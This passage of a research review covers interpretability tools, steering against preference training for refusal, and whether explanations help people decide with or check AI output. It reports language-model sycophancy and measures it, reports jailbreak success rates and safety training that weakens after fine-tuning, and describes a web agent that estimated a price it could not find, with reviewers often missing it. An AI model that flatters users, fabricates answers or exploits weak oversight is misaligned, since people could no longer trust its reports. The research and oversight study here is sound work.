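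When the whole network could change, ablation removed less information than it appeared to. After one ablation method had acted on a middle layer, a newly trained linear probe could hardly detect the background there (AUROC 0.59), but a nonlinear probe still exceeded 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again two layers later. This could happen if, for example, an activation is +2 or −2 equally often for water and close to 0 for land. Both average about 0, so a linear probe can't separate them, but squaring the activation does.

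Fel and colleagues prefer to leave the concept in place and penalise the model for relying on it, much like the explanation penalties for image classifiers. They tested this on sycophancy, measured as how often a model abandons its answer when a user objects. Sycophancy rises sharply when the language model OLMo 3 is trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The cause is hard to find in the data, because a language model labelled fewer than 1% of the answers sycophantic and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only a little.

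The best penalty kept sycophancy close to its earlier level while the model gained nearly all the usual benefit from DPO. Filtering the data, changing the rewards and adding special prompts did about as well as training more slowly. The original sycophancy probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new probe worked perfectly. Several other versions of the penalty failed, so a developer would have to test more than one.

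### Steering against preference training

Unlike DPO, steering does not change a model's weights. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared the two as ways to make models refuse harmful requests. They gave both approaches the same number of examples from the same safety dataset and tested them on three models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They used three steering methods: contrastive activation addition, which adds the average difference between activations for contrasting answers; steering with a direction from a probe; and a newer technique called flow-based steering.

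Each attack figure below is an average across two kinds of attempt to get around a model's safeguards. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

| Method | Successful attacks | Successful attacks after further training | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 56% | 20.5% | 0.659 |
| DPO | 2% | 29% | 27.7% | 0.653 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 35% | 57% | 21.7% | 0.663 |
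| Probe-based steering | 35% | 56% | 20.3% | 0.657 |
| Flow-based steering | 25% | 48% | 28.1% | 0.616 |

Two of the steering methods barely changed how often attacks succeeded. Flow-based steering made attacks succeed less often, but it was far less effective than DPO. It also caused slightly more over-refusal and lowered the MMLU score by 0.043, though the model's score on school mathematics barely changed and its coding score rose.

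Further training on harmless instructions weakened DPO's protection, raising the rate of successful attacks from 2% to 29%. DPO still did better than flow-based steering after this, but a company that lets customers fine-tune its model can't assume that the original safety training will last. Guan and colleagues restored most of the protection in the 14-billion-weight model by blocking answers that a probe flagged, which cut successful attacks from 50% to 4%. In this case, reading activations worked much better than changing them, although the check required extra computation because the probe read the activations of a separate, larger model.

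DPO led except on the smallest model, where flow-based steering sometimes matched or beat it when both learned from a small safety dataset of carefully chosen contrasting answers. With more examples, DPO kept improving, while the other two steering methods gained little. A developer with a few hundred good examples might therefore try steering first, and one with thousands should probably use DPO. Some of the comparisons rest on a single training run. None of the attacks were tailored to the defence, so a determined attacker could succeed more often.

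## Do explanations make people who decide with AI advice more accurate?

In many workplaces, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision. An explanation may help that person judge when to follow the advice. To test this, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. A comparison with people who get no help from the AI would mostly measure the value of the prediction.

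### What the meta-analyses found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

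People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), though this figure may be too high because the researchers found signs that journals favour such results. But people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). An organisation that cared only about average performance would usually have done better to give the whole task to one of them.

Explanations made no significant difference, and neither did showing how confident the AI was. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for several tasks, including two on which the AI was right 73% of the time. When people judged whether hotel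 reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so always following the AI would have been more accurate. On bird photos, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 direct comparisons between people who saw only an AI's prediction and people who also saw an explanation. Direct comparisons avoid other differences between experiments with and without explanations that could hide an effect. Explanations improved performance by an average of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). In a larger set of comparisons, people who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.59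 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction.

But the results varied a lot. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations may help in some settings and do harm in others even though the average effect is near zero.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the most realistic experiments. In a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI suspected a defect. In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest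 X-rays, seven of which showed at least one.

Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of defective boards (or X-rays with lesions) that people caught and the share of sound boards (or healthy X-rays) that they cleared.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory: defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
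| Factory: correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Factory: wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Factory: seconds per image | 5.01 | 4.88 | |
| X-rays: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays: lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| X-rays: correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| X-rays: wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |
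| X-rays: seconds per image | 10.71 | 10.29 | |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists, and they didn't slow anyone down. The factory workers followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. They could check the advice quickly by comparing the marked spot with the picture of the faultless board.

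However, the workers with heatmaps were only 0.7 points better than the AI alone. Most of the gain from heatmaps arose because the workers who had only the score did much worse than the AI. Senoner and colleagues had not told anyone how accurate the AI was, so these workers had little reason to trust the score. Telling them the AI's accuracy might have achieved some of the same gain with almost no effort, but the experiment didn't test this.

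The radiologists caught the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps. The published figures imply that their accuracy improved only because they correctly cleared more of the healthy X-rays, about 77% with heatmaps and 68% without. With heatmaps, they also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. This drop may be chance, because the AI's scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images. But it could also mean that the heatmaps helped simply by making radiologists agree more often with the AI, which was usually right.

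The gain was smaller in a study of skin cancer. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. With the AI's diagnosis alone, their balanced accuracy was 79.9%. It rose to 82.7% when the AI also named a recognised feature of melanomas or moles and marked where it appeared. With these explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

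A gain of 2.8 points means that each dermatologist got, on average, less than half an image more right. Everyone saw the images first with the plain AI and later with explanations, so some of the gain could come from practice or a second look. The researchers argue that doctors remember few medical images, but a control group that used the plain AI both times would have been more convincing. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant gain. They think that showing every explanation, including those in which the AI had little confidence, may have overloaded the dermatologists.

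Explanations written by language models have also improved accuracy in some experiments. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 difficult cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 12.2 points more accurate than those who had no AI.

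But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases with this prompt and 75% with the ordinary one, so the radiologists with explanations also had better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all versions of the advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. It did have a significant effect in a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

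Non-experts can benefit too. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations improved the performance of 4,302 online participants who sorted radiology reports into normal and abnormal. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that plain-language explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another.

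### Experiments in which they didn't

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 300 online participants read descriptions of real people and predicted either their income or whether they would reoffend. Some participants saw no AI prediction, some saw the prediction alone, and some saw the prediction with a short rule that explained it. Seeing the prediction made participants more accurate about income but not about reoffending. Adding the rule made no significant difference to accuracy on either task.

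Rules may be a dull form of explanation, so Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested written ones in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. GPT-4o explained its predictions about income or school results in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles meaningfully changed the accuracy of the 320 participants, but the explanations made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

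Explanations don't always help experts either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, tested explanations of a language model's answers with people who had backgrounds in law or administration. Participants had seven minutes to decide whether a confidentiality agreement supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. They could choose to see the model's answer and its confidence. Later groups also got an assigned role, a "don't know" option, feedback after each decision, and an explanation that either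 highlighted the words that most influenced the model or showed the training examples that had influenced it most.

| What participants had | F1 points below the model alone | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| The same, with a role and a "don't know" option | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| The same, with feedback | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% |
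| The same, with feedback and highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| The same, with feedback and training examples | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% |

Every group did much worse than the model alone. Feedback narrowed the gap by nearly eight points, and explanations narrowed it by only about one more point. People who saw explanations were less likely to be right when the model was wrong. However, the model made so few mistakes that each figure in the last column is probably based on a few dozen decisions at most.

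Some of the official answers used to score the model may have been wrong. In a follow-up, participants saw only cases where the model's answer differed from the official one. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of these decisions and concluded that the official answer was wrong in 11. With the corrected answers, participants' F1 score on these cases rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The recheck favoured participants, because the researcher changed an answer only after agreeing with their reasoning, but it suggests that people were better at catching the model's errors than the table implies.

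### How much could an explanation add?

Some of these experiments may have left little for an explanation to do. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a person in 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, they would divide like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

A person who always follows the AI is right in 90 of the 100 cases. If they instead chose the right answer whenever they and the AI disagreed, they would be right in 98, because both are wrong in the other two. An explanation that helps the person choose between the two answers can therefore add at most 8 percentage points to the accuracy of simply following the AI. To add more, it would sometimes have to lead the person to a correct answer that neither had given.

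In practice, the limit is usually lower because difficult cases tend to be difficult for both the person and the AI. If the person also gets six of the AI's ten errors wrong, perfect choices give only 94%. If errors were independent, perfect choices would have given about 95% on the bird photos and 88% on the hotel reviews. People with the AI reached 90% on the photos and 69% on the reviews, so a good explanation had much more room to help on the reviews.

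Guo and colleagues, who proved that an ideally rational decision-maker gains nothing from explanations, have developed this idea into a method for planning and interpreting experiments. It uses three quantities:

- The theoretic value is the difference between the best possible performance with all the information about each case and the best possible performance without it. It is an upper limit on what explanations could achieve.
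- The human-complementary value is the part of this that people's present decisions don't already capture.
- The behavioural value is how much better people actually do when they get the explanation.

For example, suppose half of all loan applicants default. Someone who knew nothing about an applicant could be right 50% of the time, and someone who used the application perfectly would be right 98% of the time, so the theoretic value is 48 percentage points. If loan officers who see an AI prediction without an explanation are right 88% of the time, and no rule based on their decisions could be more accurate, the human-complementary value is 10 points. If an explanation raises their accuracy to 90%, its behavioural value is 2 points, a fifth of the human-complementary value.

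Researchers can estimate the theoretic and human-complementary values before they show anyone an explanation. Guo and colleagues did this with data from two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly without explanations. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained very little information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points.

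The hotel study also tested highlights on random words. These raised accuracy by 7 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 10, so much of the gain from the real highlights may be unrelated to how the model worked. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or trust the AI more. Few of the experiments above included a sham explanation, so their gains could have a similar cause.

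If AI advice is valuable for what it adds to people's own knowledge, explanations should focus on what people don't know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, tested this with 421 people who guessed house prices and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two useful features, including the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so the AI could use information that people couldn't easily use.

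Showing people only the AI's prediction reduced their error by 5.96 percentage points, and adding ordinary SHAP scores made no difference (5.88). But when the researchers also highlighted the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own guesses, error fell by 6.94 points. The method needs a sample of earlier human decisions to identify what people are missing. The researchers also created the knowledge gap themselves, so it could be much larger or smaller in a real workplace.

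### Checking advice or being persuaded by it

An explanation can change decisions in two ways. It can help people tell good advice from bad, or it can make them more willing to follow all advice. In the example with the 90% AI, call a the share of the 18 cases in which the person accepts the AI's correct answer, and r the share of the 8 cases in which the person rejects its wrong one. If the person sticks to any answer that both agree on, the number of correct decisions is

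72 + 18a + 8r.

The percentages below for a and r are invented.

| | a | r | Correct decisions | AI errors that get through (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | 60% | 60% | 87.6 | 5.2 |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 40% | 89.6 | 6.8 |
| Explanation that people can check | 80% | 80% | 92.8 | 3.6 |
| Always following the AI | 100% | 0% | 90.0 | 10.0 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by 2 points by increasing overreliance, even though the person is no better at telling right advice from wrong. More of the AI's errors therefore get through. If the person's main job is to catch those errors, as in a hospital that fears rare but serious mistakes, the result is worse despite the higher average accuracy. If the person accepted all the AI's advice, accuracy would be exactly 90%, and the person would add nothing. If instead the AI were right in 80% of cases and the person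 in 90%, the same shift would lower accuracy by 2 points.

The factory workers' results seem to come from an explanation that people can check, while the radiologists' results seem to come more from persuasion. Marusich and colleagues found that explanations persuaded people without making them more accurate. Their exploratory analysis also suggests that the more persuasive texts made people worse at distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

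More information doesn't necessarily make advice easier to check. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, one group of radiologists saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. But when GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, this group gave the same wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the difference may partly reflect which cases it got wrong.

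Overreliance is difficult to measure because a person who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have made the mistake independently. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by asking for an answer before and after showing the advice. If the person switches from the right answer to the AI's wrong one, the advice caused the error.

Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation has to help people check a model's prediction to be useful. Fok and Weld argue that it does. Guo and colleagues reply that information can help without confirming or refuting a particular prediction. For example, a doctor who learns that a model is generally unreliable can't tell from this whether its prediction for a particular patient is wrong, but may pay more attention to something the model can't see, such as how the patient looks.

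### Feedback, practice and dividing the work

People may need experience before they can use explanations well. For example, a worker who learns after each decision whether the AI was right could discover that its heatmaps are unreliable on shiny components. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only 10 included feedback on whether decisions were correct. A typical experiment had a single session of 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback.

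People who had explanations but no feedback did worse with the AI than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). People who had both explanations and feedback tended to do better than that baseline (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn how reliable the AI is.

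This is only a correlation, because none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. The result for explanations with feedback also rests on 24 of the 370 measurements. The contract study did add feedback as a separate step, and it helped people who had no explanations. Feedback may be necessary for explanations to help in some tasks, but it isn't always enough. Alufaisan's and Marusich's participants got feedback after every decision, along with several practice rounds, and the explanations still didn't improve their accuracy.

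Feedback on outcomes is also harder to provide outside an experiment. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have defaulted. An employer could instead train people on old cases with known outcomes, provided the AI makes similar mistakes on new cases.

Another possibility is to have people decide only some cases. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues calculated that if people saw only the contracts that the model got wrong, the combined score would be 92.6%, 13.9 points higher than their best group's. That would require a program that detects the model's errors. The best one they built found only 30% of them, and in their tests, such programs found fewer errors when given the model's highlights. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On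 average, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference was not significant.

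## Do explanations save time for people who check AI output?

Heatmaps hardly changed how long factory workers and radiologists spent on each image, but those people were making decisions with an AI's advice. Increasingly, an AI does a whole task, such as writing code or extracting data from documents, and a person only checks the result. In that case, an explanation could be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the checker more accurate, as long as it shortens the check and doesn't cause them to miss more errors.

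Checking AI output can take a large share of the time AI is supposed to save. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. If experts review everything, even an instant and perfect model can make the work only 3.7 times as fast.

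Reviewers also seem to be paying less attention as output grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026, while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. (Better code could also need fewer comments.)

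### When is checking worth the effort?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they could lose from a mistake. If checking with an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task from scratch, many people will accept the answer unchecked. So an explanation helps only if it is quicker to check than the output itself.

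In five experiments, a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On hard mazes, where the explanation saved more effort, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they had one. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer earned them more money.

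Explanations work unusually well for mazes. If the AI highlights a path to the exit, a person can check it by tracing it, which is much quicker than searching for one. If the path runs through a wall, the AI's reasoning is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that most explanations don't make answers easier to check in this way. A list of the features that influenced a prediction describes how the model reached its answer, but doesn't let a person tell whether the answer is right.

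Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. The difference between the two groups is probably a little overstated, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations.

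Lijo turns the trade-off into a formula for how long a person should check. Let q be the share of outputs that contain an error, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes it costs somebody later if the reviewer misses it. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than a minute of expected loss:

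(q(c − R)/κ) · e^(−V/κ) > 1.

The best checking time is therefore

V = κ · ln(q(c − R)/κ),

or zero if q is below κ/(c − R). Someone who checks for this long lets errors through in a share κ/(c − R) of outputs, and q does not appear in that expression. A more accurate model therefore shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the number of missed errors, until it is so accurate that checking no longer pays. Making errors quicker to find reduces both the checking time and the misses when errors are common enough.

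Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and each error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to fix, or 10 hours to fix if the reviewer misses it. The table compares two kinds of explanation.

| | Checking time per output | Missed errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.9 minutes | 8.5 |
| Explanation that halves the time to find an error | 6.2 minutes | 4.2 |
| Explanation that makes the reviewer expect half as many errors | 5.4 minutes | 16.9 |

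The explanation that merely reassures the reviewer doubles the number of missed errors, but it saves the most time, so it would rank first in an experiment that measured only time. The exact numbers depend on Lijo's simple model of searching, in which each output has at most one error. But Lijo proves that, however reviewers search, trusting the AI too much never leads them to check more or catch more errors.

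### What is a saved minute worth?

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Without explanations, each review takes 4 minutes and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. With explanations, each review takes 2.5 minutes and they catch 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

The company saves 1,000 × 1.5 minutes, or 25 hours, but reviewers miss 20 errors instead of 10. That is 2.5 hours saved per extra missed error, so the explanations are worthwhile only if a missed error does less harm than losing 2.5 hours of work. Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost. Researchers can use it to report their results without deciding how bad an error is, which varies by task. A wrong figure in a board memo, for example, does more harm than a wrong colour on a slide.

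Two experiments with real reviewers found a similar trade-off. *HoT* (2025) tested a prompt that makes a language model mark the key facts in a question and the places where its reasoning uses them, so that the interface can highlight both. Each of 63 students judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, while others saw the same reasoning as plain text.

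Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked 162 people to check an AI's answers about details in science articles, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer in a keyword search, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns for this study are calculated from its overall accuracy and acceptance rates.

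| What reviewers saw | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoT: plain reasoning | 62.4 | 72% | 79% |
| HoT: highlighted reasoning | 47.3 | 55% | 84% |
| CSIRO: whole article | 45.8 | 74% | 91% |
| CSIRO: retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 84% |
| CSIRO: model-written explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 98% |

In both experiments, explanations made reviewers faster and more willing to accept whatever the AI produced. In the CSIRO study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%), because most answers were correct and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those. Overall accuracy therefore does not show how many errors they missed.

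Showing people three retrieved paragraphs instead of the whole article cut checking time by 28%, with no sign that they caught fewer errors. But they also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out evidence they needed. The paragraphs came from a keyword search, which is not an interpretability method because it provides evidence about the answer but no information about how the model produced it.

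The comparison also put the explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that "a different AI will check the answer". The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. An explanation that gave the case for and against each answer might have misled fewer people. The effect also seems to depend on the kind of answer. Explanations made little difference for short facts but lowered accuracy for lists and summaries, which are more tedious to check.

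The invented case left out the time that false rejections take up. Suppose the students in the highlighting experiment had reviewed 1,000 answers with 50 errors, at the same speed and with the same success rates. The highlights would have saved 4.2 hours and let about 9 more errors through, which is a net time saving only if each missed error wastes less than 29 minutes. But the students would also have rejected 54 fewer correct answers. If each false rejection wastes ten minutes, that limit rises to about an hour and a half. The highlights would also have raised the students' overall accuracy if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. But people may search less carefully when errors are rare, which would make these estimates too optimistic.

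### Checking an agent's work

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. Most agents produce a trace, a log of their actions and stated reasons, often with screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a Microsoft Research project, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people can use a trace to check an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

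In the first study, people used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three people noticed. Participants found the agent's traces long and repetitive. Some noticed a problem but trusted the agent anyway, including one who saw that it wasn't using the official website.

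The second study tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at about nine minutes for a wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text. The study used different tasks for each kind of summary, so the tasks may explain some of these differences.

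People who missed an error often said that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. This would explain the flowchart's poor result. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price in one step, and a summary of the plan leaves that step out.

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace, so clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The numbers of errors caught were calculated from the published averages.

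| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with both interfaces. Their accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface because they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace. When people caught an error, they were 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but the confidence interval includes zero. Across all answers, they were only 12 seconds faster.

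The change in confidence is more worrying. People who missed an error were fairly unsure of themselves with the ordinary trace but more confident with the new interface, so in a real job they might be less likely to look again or ask a colleague.

One cause may be the green check marks beside requirements that the agent had supposedly met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the lists of requirements by hand from the agent's own trace, so false statements in the trace also got check marks. A commercial version would have to generate the lists automatically, which would take computation and could introduce more errors. However, participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the interface's benefit for people who wouldn't make that effort.

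### Do better layouts and warnings help?

The same reasoning can be easier to check when it is displayed differently. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Some students saw ordinary text, while others could step through highlighted text, lines of simple code, or a graph that linked the quantities in the problem. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the wrong step.

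| Display | Correct judgements | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The paper's abstract describes the interactive displays as faster, but no two displays differed significantly in time. The paper also gives the same test statistic and p-value for judgements, wrong steps and time, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three.

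The gain in accuracy is more convincing, though nine of the ten solutions each student checked were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. The results for finding the faulty step are better evidence, because a student can't find it just by being suspicious. But because each student saw only one correct solution, the experiment provides little evidence about how people would use these displays at work, where most outputs are correct and people are tempted to accept them all. The interactive versions also added a summary of each problem, which might have helped by itself.

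Another approach is to mark the sentences most likely to be wrong, so that people know where to look. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested this with 12 people and AI-written answers about a fictional company's documents. GPT-5 had flagged sentences that contradicted the documents or were not supported by them. Participants saw 20 answers with each of four displays. They could open the documents and had up to five minutes to answer three quiz questions about the content.

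| Display | Quiz accuracy | Documents opened (per 20 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% | – |
| One colour for every suspicious sentence | 84.4% | – |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% | 12.3 |
| Two colours and a written reason for each flag | 86.9% | 9.1 |

All three kinds of warning improved quiz scores, and most of the gain came from simply marking the suspicious sentences. Adding a second colour or written reasons made no clear further difference, and using two colours instead of one made people about 11% slower. Yet participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, with written reasons at the top. A company that chose an interface by asking its reviewers would probably pay for explanations that had no measurable benefit in this study.

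Participants also opened the documents less often when they had written reasons, though the evidence for this drop is weak. Judging by some of their comments, they may have read the reasons instead. The quiz measured review only indirectly, because it tested whether people got the right information rather than whether they spotted the errors.

The warnings in this experiment were unusually reliable. GPT-5 produced them after writing the material and inserting the errors itself. It flagged all 48 contradictory sentences and all 56 unsupported ones, though it miscategorized two of the unsupported ones. Kamei and colleagues cite a score of only 0.71 out of 1 for hallucination detection on another dataset. In a follow-up with the same 12 people, the researchers reversed the labels on half of the answers. Quiz accuracy was 78.6% on the answers with reversed labels and 90.0% on the others. The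 two sets contained different questions, but the result suggests that bad warnings could cancel the benefit of good ones.

### How many clean audits justify skipping review?

The largest saving would come from not reviewing an output at all. In Lijo's model, this makes sense once the error rate is below κ/(c − R), which is about 0.85% if an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and costs 10 hours if missed. But the operator first has to know the error rate. If it is q, the chance that k randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than q, the operator needs enough clean audits to push this chance down to 5%:

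(1 − q)^k ≤ 0.05, which gives k ≈ 3/q.

An operator who can tolerate an error rate of 0.85% needs to check 352 outputs and find them all correct. If the operator can tolerate 4.5%, 67 are enough. The result applies only to the kind of task that the operator audited, and a new model would need new audits.

Lijo also tested what happens when reviewers stop checking too early, using AI models instead of people as the reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs against company filings and could look up nine figures for each brief. According to the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the prompt gave this true rate, the reviewer missed no errors. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and a wrong figure remained in 9 of 40 briefs.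 Using the times in the prompt, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes per brief.

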